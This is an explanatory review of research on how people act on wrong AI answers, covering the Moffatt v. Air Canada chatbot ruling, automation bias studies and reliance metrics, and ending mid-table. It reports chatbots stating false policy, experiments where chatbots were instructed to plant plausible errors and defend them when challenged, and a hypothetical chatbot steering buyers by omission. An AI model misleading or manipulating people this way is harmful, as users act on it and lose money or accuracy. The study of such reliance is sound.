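# Do people act on what AI gets wrong? Measuring reliance on AI falsehoods by behaviour and not by stated belief

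## What is the difference between believing an AI's falsehood and acting on it?

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system's output determine what one answers, chooses or does. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers study it, especially when the output is wrong. A person who receives a wrong output may believe it or act on it. Belief and action often go together, but either can occur alone. Researchers can detect a belief with a questionnaire, but they need a record of what the person did to observe an action.

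### From a false sentence to a loss

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot falsely replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada's policy excluded claims after travel, and a page one click away said so. Moffatt bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, filed a claim within the week and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unclear whether the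 case involved a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT.

The chatbot produced a false output. Moffatt noticed it, believed it, planned to fly now and claim later, bought the tickets, and lost money. This sequence can stop at any step. A passenger might skim past the deadline, read it but doubt it, believe it but stay at home anyway, or intend to claim but never submit the form.

The consequence is hard to pin down because a loss depends on what would otherwise have happened. The tribunal compared what Moffatt paid with what the same two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, C$979.48 with taxes and charges. But it also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full fare. If Moffatt would otherwise not have travelled at all, the false answer cost Moffatt the whole price of the tickets, though that money bought a visit to the family. Given the same answer,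 a passenger who had never heard of bereavement rates and would have paid full fare regardless would have lost only the time spent on a hopeless claim.

Belief is the hardest step to observe. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's account of relying on the chatbot and found that Moffatt's conduct was consistent with it. But even careful people can give misleading accounts afterwards. In *Automation bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been there.

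### Four passengers, one wrong answer

Moffatt believed the chatbot's reply and acted on it. Other passengers who got the same reply could have believed it without acting on it, acted on it without believing it, or done neither.

A passenger may believe a chatbot's false answer but not buy a ticket because the full fare exceeds their credit limit. A survey would record the false belief, but the airline's sales records would show no purchase. A trickier case is a passenger who believes the answer and buys a ticket, but would have bought it whatever the chatbot said. The purchase is consistent with the belief but wasn't caused by it. To show reliance, researchers therefore need some idea of what the person would have done without the AI's output, as well as evidence that the person's action matched it.

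People often act on a claim without believing it. For example, a passenger who has already flown suspects the chatbot is wrong and gives its 90-day rule one chance in five of being right. The refund would be about C$650, so filing is worth about C$130 on average. The form takes only ten minutes, so the passenger files, and if the rule is wrong, loses only that time. A passenger who acts on the answer before the flight can lose the refund itself. This passenger half doubts the answer, but checking it would mean waiting in a telephone queue on the day of a death in the family. So the passenger books at full fare, leaves the claim for later, and misses the only period in which the airline would have accepted it.

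*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes an explanation of this behaviour borrowed from economics: people weigh, often unconsciously, the time and effort a task requires against what they stand to gain. By this reasoning, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the value of the time and effort the check takes. With C$650 at stake and a one-in-ten chance of error, that limit is C$65. People who value the time and effort at more than that will go ahead despite their doubts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

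The last kind of passenger neither believes the falsehood nor acts on it. This passenger opens the linked page, sees that it contradicts the chatbot, telephones the airline and applies before travelling. Someone who never read as far as the deadline also belongs in this group, so a passenger can avoid the mistake without being vigilant.

We would group Moffatt with the passenger who stayed at home if we surveyed the four about what they believed, but with the doubter if we looked at their claims and purchases.

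### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish between beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A belief is something a person takes to be true, here that claims stay open for 90 days. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation based on beliefs, and an intention is a plan to act. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

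In their influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See applied this sequence to people working with machines. They defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other authors had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. They wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

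Trust is also broader than belief in any one claim. Moffatt could have believed the 90-day rule without holding any opinion of chatbots in general. The British consumer organisation Which?, in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, reported a survey of 4,189 adults in September 2025. Of the half who used AI to search the web, 47% said they trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. In a separate test of six AI tools, Microsoft's Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. Which? called the poor advice costly "if followed", but the survey measured only general trust in AI answers. Nobody observed whether any respondent read the refund claim, believed it or booked a flight because of it.

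Reliance means acting on an AI's output, whatever the person thinks of the AI. Overreliance is relying on output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as an action, not a feeling, and lists motives for relying that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. Yet it also describes overreliance as typically unintentional and arising from misplaced trust or expectations. That description does not fit the passenger who booked at full fare to avoid a telephone queue, who chose to go ahead while half doubting the chatbot's answer. It seems better to leave causes out of the definition and look for them through experiments.

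Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over available information that contradicts it. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, chiefly by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worried that cockpit computers introduced to reduce human error were creating new kinds of it. They distinguished commission errors, in which people do something wrong because the system advised it, from omission errors, in which people fail to do something necessary because the system didn't prompt them. Moffatt made a commission error by booking on the chatbot's advice, contrary to the policy on the linked page. If the chatbot had described the discount but left out the rule about applying before travel, a passenger who then failed to apply in time would have made an omission error.

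*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times, and six times it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

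Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, against 0.18 for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Asked afterwards, they estimated that about 82% of its directives were accurate, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain why they followed the wrong ones. Opinion still mattered somewhat, since Skitka's table of correlations shows that students who estimated more wrong directives had followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although a sentence in the discussion of those results states the reverse.

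Researchers cannot tell from a commission error what the person believed when acting. Skitka's definition covers both the student who never looked at the gauge and the one who looked but followed the aid anyway. The first may have had a false belief about the gauge, while the second saw the correct reading and acted against it.

### Three things called "wrong AI"

Skitka's six false directives were errors that the experimenters planted to isolate the effect. When researchers write that people followed a wrong or misleading AI, they may mean planted errors like these, a model instructed to argue for a false answer, or a model steering people towards a chosen option. The refund case shows how different these situations are.

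An experimenter would plant the error by inserting "90 days" into an otherwise accurate set of answers, then count how many passengers acted on it. This measures how often people fail to catch a mistake, which depends heavily on how many correct answers surround it. People have little reason to look for errors when one output in a hundred is wrong, but they would soon learn to check if half were wrong.

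A model told to argue for the 90-day rule can invent a reason for it, cite a policy that does not exist, and answer the passenger's objections. An experiment of this kind measures persuasion, and a high success rate need not carry over to ordinary errors, which usually come without supporting arguments. Results for errors stated without argument need not carry over to persuasion either. People who let such an error through because they never thought about it might resist once an argument made them think, while people who would spot the error at once might be persuaded by an argument for it.

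An AI can steer people without telling them anything false. An airline could instruct its chatbot to sell full-fare tickets, and the chatbot could truthfully say that few seats remain and that a full-fare ticket allows changes, while never mentioning bereavement fares. The passenger might then make a bad purchase without believing anything false. Checking the chatbot's claims against the policy page would confirm them all, so a habit that protects people against planted errors might do little here. But a steered passenger may be no worse off if the full-fare ticket happens to suit them, so a changed choice shows that the chatbot had influence, while showing harm requires separate evidence.

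The Air Canada error fits none of these set-ups, because the tribunal found that it was careless rather than deliberate. Such errors occur where a system happens to be weak, and an experimenter who plants errors has to guess how obvious the unplanned ones would be to users.

### Reasonable reliance that ends badly

Accepting an AI's wrong answer is not always foolish, though calling every such case "overreliance" suggests that it is. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, it is sensible to take the AI's. In the one case in a hundred thousand where the AI is wrong, the usual definition would class this as inappropriate reliance, even though the decision was no worse than in the cases that turned out well. Fok and Weld compare it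 to seeing the best doctor in the world and having an unlucky outcome. They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

How we interpret experiments depends on how we define overreliance. Suppose an AI is right on 90 cases in 100 and a person alone on 70. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. But if overreliance means accepting wrong advice, all ten of the resulting mistakes count as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the contradiction this produces in published work. People assisted by an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it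 more, yet most of their lost points come from accepting its errors, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define overreliance as following the AI more often than that decision-maker would when the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Someone who follows the AI at the right overall rate but on the wrong occasions is not over-relying on it but failing to tell good advice from bad.

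A student in Skitka's study who followed the aid blindly would have got 88 of the 100 events right. Students without the aid averaged about 84, and students with it about 89. Blindly following the aid was thus better than the average unaided performance, and it took less attention. Checking the gauges and map would have been better still, since they were always right and the students knew it.

How much checking is enough depends on the time and effort it takes and the errors it would catch. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of AI that helps people find faulty products, points out that nobody can judge whether people overrely on a system without first saying how much checking would be optimal. Finding the one faulty chocolate bar in several hundred that the AI missed may not be worth much time and effort.

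Moffatt had more at stake, and checking took one click. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its site against another, and held that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part was accurate and another was not. Opening the link would have shown two contradictory statements from the same company, and Moffatt would still have had to phone to find out which was right. The ruling looks generous if we consider only the expected loss, since even a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing C$650 is worth C$6.50, more than most people would ask for opening a link. But that calculation applies only to a passenger who suspects an error and knows where to find the correct rule.

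## How is reliance on a wrong answer turned into a number?

Nobody asked Moffatt how bereavement fares worked before the chatbot replied, so the tribunal had to judge afterwards what difference the reply had made. Experimenters can ask people first, and most measures of reliance compare those answers with the ones people give after seeing the AI's output. The measures differ mainly in which people and answers they count, which can change the result a great deal.

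### Answer, advice, answer again

Psychologists who study advice call the usual set-up a judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is the human or AI giving advice. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers the same question again.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this procedure with hotel reviews, some genuine and some written to deceive. Each of 200 people judged 16 reviews. For each review, they read the plain text, marked it as genuine or fake and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Each correct decision earned 12 cents on top of a base payment of €5.83. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but the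 experimenters chose the 16 so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. A random selection would have shown each participant only about two wrong verdicts.

This procedure is now standard. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. The first answer helps show whether a person whose final answer matches wrong advice got it from the AI or made the mistake independently. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the difference matters ethically, because wrong advice can lead a competent person to abandon the right answer, whereas someone who was already wrong would have made the mistake anyway.

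### One hundred cases of wrong advice

An invented example shows how the measures work. In each of 100 cases, a person answers a multiple-choice question and then gets wrong advice from the AI. The person's first answer is right in 60 cases, the same wrong answer the AI will give in 25, and a different wrong answer in 15. After seeing the advice, people switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 60 cases and 6 of the 15. They keep their first answer in all the other cases.

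The follow rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final answer matches the advice. The harmful switch rate is the share of people starting with the right answer who changed to the wrong one. Accuracy loss is the share of right answers in a no-advice control group minus the share among people who saw the wrong advice. The control group is randomly assigned and does the same task without the AI. In this example, it also gets 60 in 100 right.

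| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | (25 + 24 + 6) ÷ 100 | 55% |
| Harmful switch rate | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% |
| Reliance level, as Guo and colleagues define it | (24 + 6) ÷ (60 + 15) | 40% |
| Over-reliance, as Raees and Papangelis define it | 24 ÷ (60 + 15) | 32% |
| Accuracy loss | 60% − 36% | 24 points |

A journalist could accurately report that most people go along with wrong AI advice, that AI misleads four in ten people who had the right answer, or that bad advice lowers scores by 24 points. The first figure, the follow rate, is the highest because it includes the 25 people who already held the AI's wrong answer, which the advice did not change. The second, the harmful switch rate, excludes them, but also excludes the six people who followed the AI from one wrong answer to another. Those six do not affect accuracy either, since they would have scored nothing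 anyway.

Accuracy loss also depends on how many people started with the right answer. If only 30 had started right and 40% of them had switched, accuracy would have fallen by 12 points instead of 24, although they were just as easy to mislead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate people's reliance on AI with the quality of their decisions. The harmful switch rate is the better measure of how easily an AI misleads people, while accuracy loss is better for measuring the damage it does in a given group. The follow rate alone is weak evidence of either, because nobody can tell how much of it is coincidence.

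### The trouble with asking first

Asking people for a first answer may change what they do next. They may want to defend that answer, and they are better placed to notice a mistake if they have already worked through the problem. Either effect would make them look more resistant to wrong advice than they are in ordinary use, where many people ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. But people might also take a second request for an answer as a hint that the experimenter expects a revision, which would make them look less resistant.

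There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of each kind of error. A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues casts some doubt on that conclusion, because the best achievable score differed between the two groups.

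Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a control group that gets no advice. In the invented example, 25% of the control group would give the AI's wrong answer without seeing it, and 55% of people who see the advice would give it, so the advice adds 30 percentage points. Of every 100 people who see the advice, 25 would have given that answer anyway. The advice could change the answers of only the other 75, and it changed 30 of them, or 40%. The before-and-after record gives the same figure. This method assumes that nobody who already agreed with the AI moved away from its answer. It also works only for groups, because it cannot identify which individuals switched.

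A control group can also reveal a harm that the usual measures miss. Schemmer and colleagues exclude people whose first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether they then relied on the AI or on themselves. But wrong advice may discourage these people from correcting their own mistakes. Suppose a control group answers twice without advice, and 5 of the 25 people who first give a particular wrong answer correct it the second time. If another 25 people start with the same wrong answer, see the AI agree with it, and never correct it, the advice has prevented five corrections, none of which the harmful switch rate includes.

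### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

A person can achieve a harmful switch rate of zero by ignoring the AI completely. Schemmer and colleagues therefore report two ratios together:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people adopted right advice, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

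In the invented example, relative self-reliance is 36 out of 60, or 60%. It equals 100% minus the harmful switch rate, as long as nobody switches from a right answer to a third option. Relative AI reliance can't be calculated because all the advice in the example is wrong.

In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without highlighting abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 72%) and a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time (a relative AI reliance of 30%). Since they switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, they seem to have been reluctant to change their answers rather than able to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

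With the highlighting, people took right advice more often (39%) and resisted wrong advice about as often as before (69%). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the explanations had not simply made people more compliant. That may be true, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and finding one effect significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested for such a difference directly. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

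Reporting only one of the ratios can make a trade-off look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance, meaning they took correct advice more often, than people whose explanations only pointed out important features. But they were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who received no explanation.

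Both ratios become unreliable when there are few cases. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment received eight wrong verdicts. If they were right at first on about half of those, as they were overall, each person's self-reliance score depended on about four reviews, and a single switch would move it by about 25 points. The first answers were also weak evidence of knowledge. Participants without highlighting judged 55.5% of the reviews correctly before they saw the AI, when chance would give 50%. If people either knew the answer or guessed, about four in five of their right first answers were lucky guesses. The harmful switch rate doesn't distinguish between people who gave up a guess because the AI disagreed and people who gave up something they knew.

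### Discernment and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from background noise, separates people who follow wrong advice because they can't tell it from right advice from those who are willing to accept almost any advice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who supervise AI systems. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on their approach to analyse how people take advice.

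The calculation starts with two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often people follow right advice that contradicts their own answer. The false alarm rate, F, is how often they follow wrong advice that contradicts their own answer. A function called Z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
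- response bias: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

In the invented example, F is 40%. If people also followed right advice 40% of the time, d′ would be 0, and both rates would reflect only how willing they were to switch. If they followed right advice 70% of the time, d′ would be about 0.8. The harmful switch rate would be 40% in both cases, but in the second, people would be using an imperfect tool sensibly.

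Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and checking headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to take either.

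That reluctance protected people from AI errors but left them with fewer right answers overall. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong, and in about 13 the reverse was true. At the rates above, people ended up with the right answer in between 17 and 18 of those 34 disagreements. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have got 21 right.

The remedy depends on the task. In a dataset of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone were 51% accurate, so people would have done better by accepting more advice, even without improving at telling right advice from wrong. In a dataset of book reviews, the AI was 84% accurate and people 88%, so accepting more advice would have made people less accurate. They needed to get better at spotting which advice was right.

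Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how the two rates affect accuracy. Write h for a person's accuracy alone and a for the AI's:

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts right advice. The formula assumes that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. If people are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the hit and false alarm rates are both 40%, accuracy with advice is 68%. If a new design makes people more compliant and raises both rates to 80%, accuracy rises to 76%. The harmful switch rate has doubled and people are no better at spotting errors, but an experimenter who measured only accuracy would call the design a success.

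The formula also shows how much a result can depend on the share of wrong advice the experimenters choose. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, half the advice was wrong, and the accuracy of people who saw no highlighting fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the advice. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, as it was on reviews in general, the same rates of switching would have raised their accuracy to about 65%, though they might also have switched more often.

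d′ and c can measure different things in different studies. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words. A hit was correctly spotting a theme, so c measured how much evidence people needed before saying one was present, not how readily they accepted AI advice. People who received AI recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI, and those who also received explanations needed less still. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed that the recommendations changed which mistakes people tended to make.

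### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Signal detection treats every mistake as equally serious. Guo and colleagues instead measure how much people lose by relying on AI badly, in the units of the task's payoff. They compare people with the ideally rational decision-maker from their definition of overreliance, who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's whenever the two differ.

In another invented example, a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 routine cases but only 30% of the 50 unusual ones. Someone who always followed the AI would get 60 right (45 routine and 15 unusual). Someone who followed it in the routine cases and overruled it in the unusual ones would get 80 right (45 and 35). That is the best possible score, 20 points higher than always following the AI.

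An actual participant follows the AI 60 times, 10 more than they should have, in 40 of the routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones, and can expect to get 64 right. Someone who followed it in the best 60 cases would have got 76 right. So the participant lost 4 points (80 − 76) by relying on the AI too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 points (76 − 64) by relying on it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the 20 points available, giving 20% and 60%. This person would gain far more from learning to recognise unusual cases than from trusting the AI a little less.

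Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that very little of their loss in performance came from this and most came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

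The same method can show that an experiment was poorly designed. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that following it every time would have beaten them in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so the participants had almost no chance of improving on the AI, however well they judged its advice.

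The weakness of this approach is that researchers must work out what an ideal decision-maker would know. If every case in the data is unique, calculating the best choice from the results in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance. The standard is then impossibly high, and people appear to lose more than they could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated their calculations with similar cases grouped together, which lowers the standard, and reached the same conclusions. But the ideal decision-maker also knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case, which participants may have had no way to learn.

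### When the answer is a number

People can also follow advice part of the way. Suppose a traveller guesses that a taxi from the airport will cost $40. An AI wrongly gives the fare as $80, and the traveller settles on $50. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Here it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it, and 1 that they adopted it completely. An average of 0.5 could therefore describe a group in which everyone moves halfway, or one in which half adopt the advice completely and half ignore it. If the advice is dangerously wrong, the two groups face very different risks.

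The weight of advice also doesn't measure harm. If the true fare is $60, a traveller who moves halfway towards the AI's wrong answer gets it exactly right. To measure harm, researchers have to compare the error in people's estimates before and after they see the advice.

The formula can't be used when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would divide by zero. Researchers therefore have to leave out every case in which the AI confirmed someone's estimate. The formula can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. A traveller who guesses $79, is told $80 and settles on $82 has a weight of advice of 3, and a few such values can distort an average.

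*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI assistance in pathology, uses a formula that avoids extreme values. It divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by that distance plus the distance from their final estimate to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1, and it equals the ordinary weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. But the formula ignores the direction of the move. If the traveller distrusts the $80 figure so much that they lower their guess from $40 to $30, the ordinary formula gives −0.25, while the alternative gives 0.17, as if they had partly followed the advice.

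### Copying, pasting and scrolling

Much of what people do with chatbots has no single answer that they could give before and after using the chatbot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed the chatbot to make plausible errors and defend them if challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses.

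The researchers first measured overreliance by its results. They counted how many planted errors ended up in the finished text, out of 11 for the summary and 20 for the trip. For the ranking, they compared how far people's rankings were from an expert ranking with and without the chatbot. They then cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, labelled each stretch with the person's score for the whole task, and used software to group similar stretches. Of 154 groups, 18 were reliably associated with high or low overreliance.

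In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds, while others read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves. People with low overreliance also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and they made small changes to particular sentences when they summarised the article.

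Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and deleted questions to the chatbot. They seemed to have doubts, and some asked it about points where they disagreed, but their overreliance scores were high. One explained that the chatbot "convinced me". In a recording, a pause like this can look like careful thought, even though the person was asking the chatbot whether its own answer was wrong.

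These recordings can't replace planted errors. The researchers needed the errors to find out which behaviours went with overreliance, and part of the link is mechanical, because anyone who pastes a paragraph without editing it also pastes any mistakes in it. If the chatbot had been right, the same behaviour would have been an efficient way to plan a trip. A program that monitored copying and pasting could detect reliance on a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot was wrong.

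The scores don't show whether a person corrected an error or never saw it. Someone who never asked about museums would not have seen a false admission price, but would score as well on that item as someone who corrected it. Every stretch of a recording also gets the score for the whole task, so a minute spent carefully checking a fact has the same label as one spent pasting three paragraphs unread. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit on each task, low motivation or inexperience could also have produced some of the patterns. They consider their data too limited to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour.

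## How often do people follow wrong AI answers in controlled tests?

In experiments published in 2026, the share of people who followed a wrong AI answer ranged from 1.5% to about 80%. The studies behind those two figures counted different cases. The experiments also differed in how much participants knew about the subject and whether they could find out that the AI was wrong.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

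In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people in a university laboratory solved the puzzles alone. Another 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

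When the chatbot was instructed to give wrong answers, people opened the chat on 53% of puzzles. Once they did, they followed its wrong answer 80% of the time, whereas people followed right answers 93% of the time. Across all puzzles with a wrong chatbot, whether or not people opened the chat, accuracy was 31.5%, only 14 points below the 45.8% accuracy of people working alone.

To see how both results can be true, suppose 100 people each face a puzzle that the chatbot will get wrong. About 47 never open the chat, so its error can't affect them. If the 53 who open it are as good at puzzles as the people who worked alone, 24 of them would have got the puzzle right without the chatbot. The other 29 would have got it wrong anyway, many of them with the same tempting answer the chatbot gives. About 11 of the 53 reject the chatbot's answer, so at most 11 get the puzzle right, which is at least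 13 fewer than without the chatbot. That is close to the 14-point drop that Shaw and Nave observed. It also implies a harmful switch rate of a little over half among people who opened the chat, well below the follow rate of 80%.

The 14-point fall is a better measure of damage than the 80% figure, because who had a chatbot and when it was wrong were decided at random. The 80% figure covers only people who chose to open the chat, and those who said they enjoy hard thinking opened it less often.

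At the end, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. The chatbot was right on about half of the puzzles, so their overall accuracy was also higher, but only by about 5 points.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72% with it, 75% without). Participants with the limit followed right advice less often (67% against 80%), perhaps because 30 seconds is a short time to question a chatbot, read its reply and type an answer.

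In the combined data from all three experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles without a chatbot and on puzzles with a correct one. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot softens the effect of time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy with right advice was 71% under the time limit and 80% without it, but this smaller drop may have more to do with who chose to use the chatbot.

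In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong was 45.5%, compared with 30.7% for the others.

Payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles themselves, which could explain their apparent success as a defence against wrong advice. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, 64.2% of the paid group were right, compared with 42.4% of the unpaid group. Compared with those baselines, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points in the paid group and 12 in the unpaid group, so each group lost just under 30% of the right answers it would otherwise have given. The baselines rest on a single puzzle per person, so the true shares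 could differ somewhat, but it is hard to conclude from this experiment that paid and informed people were harder to mislead. Shaw and Nave also did not test payment and feedback separately, as other researchers have since done.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond when they are paid but get no feedback. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. In most of the experiments, people who consulted it saw one of three wrong replies that the researchers had saved.

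Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. Because declining is a behaviour, it can show reliance without asking participants about trust. It also matters in practice, since a traveller who admits not knowing an airline's refund rule is likely to call and ask.

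In the second experiment, with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. The last three experiments also measured accuracy and varied payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
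|---|---|---|---|---|---|
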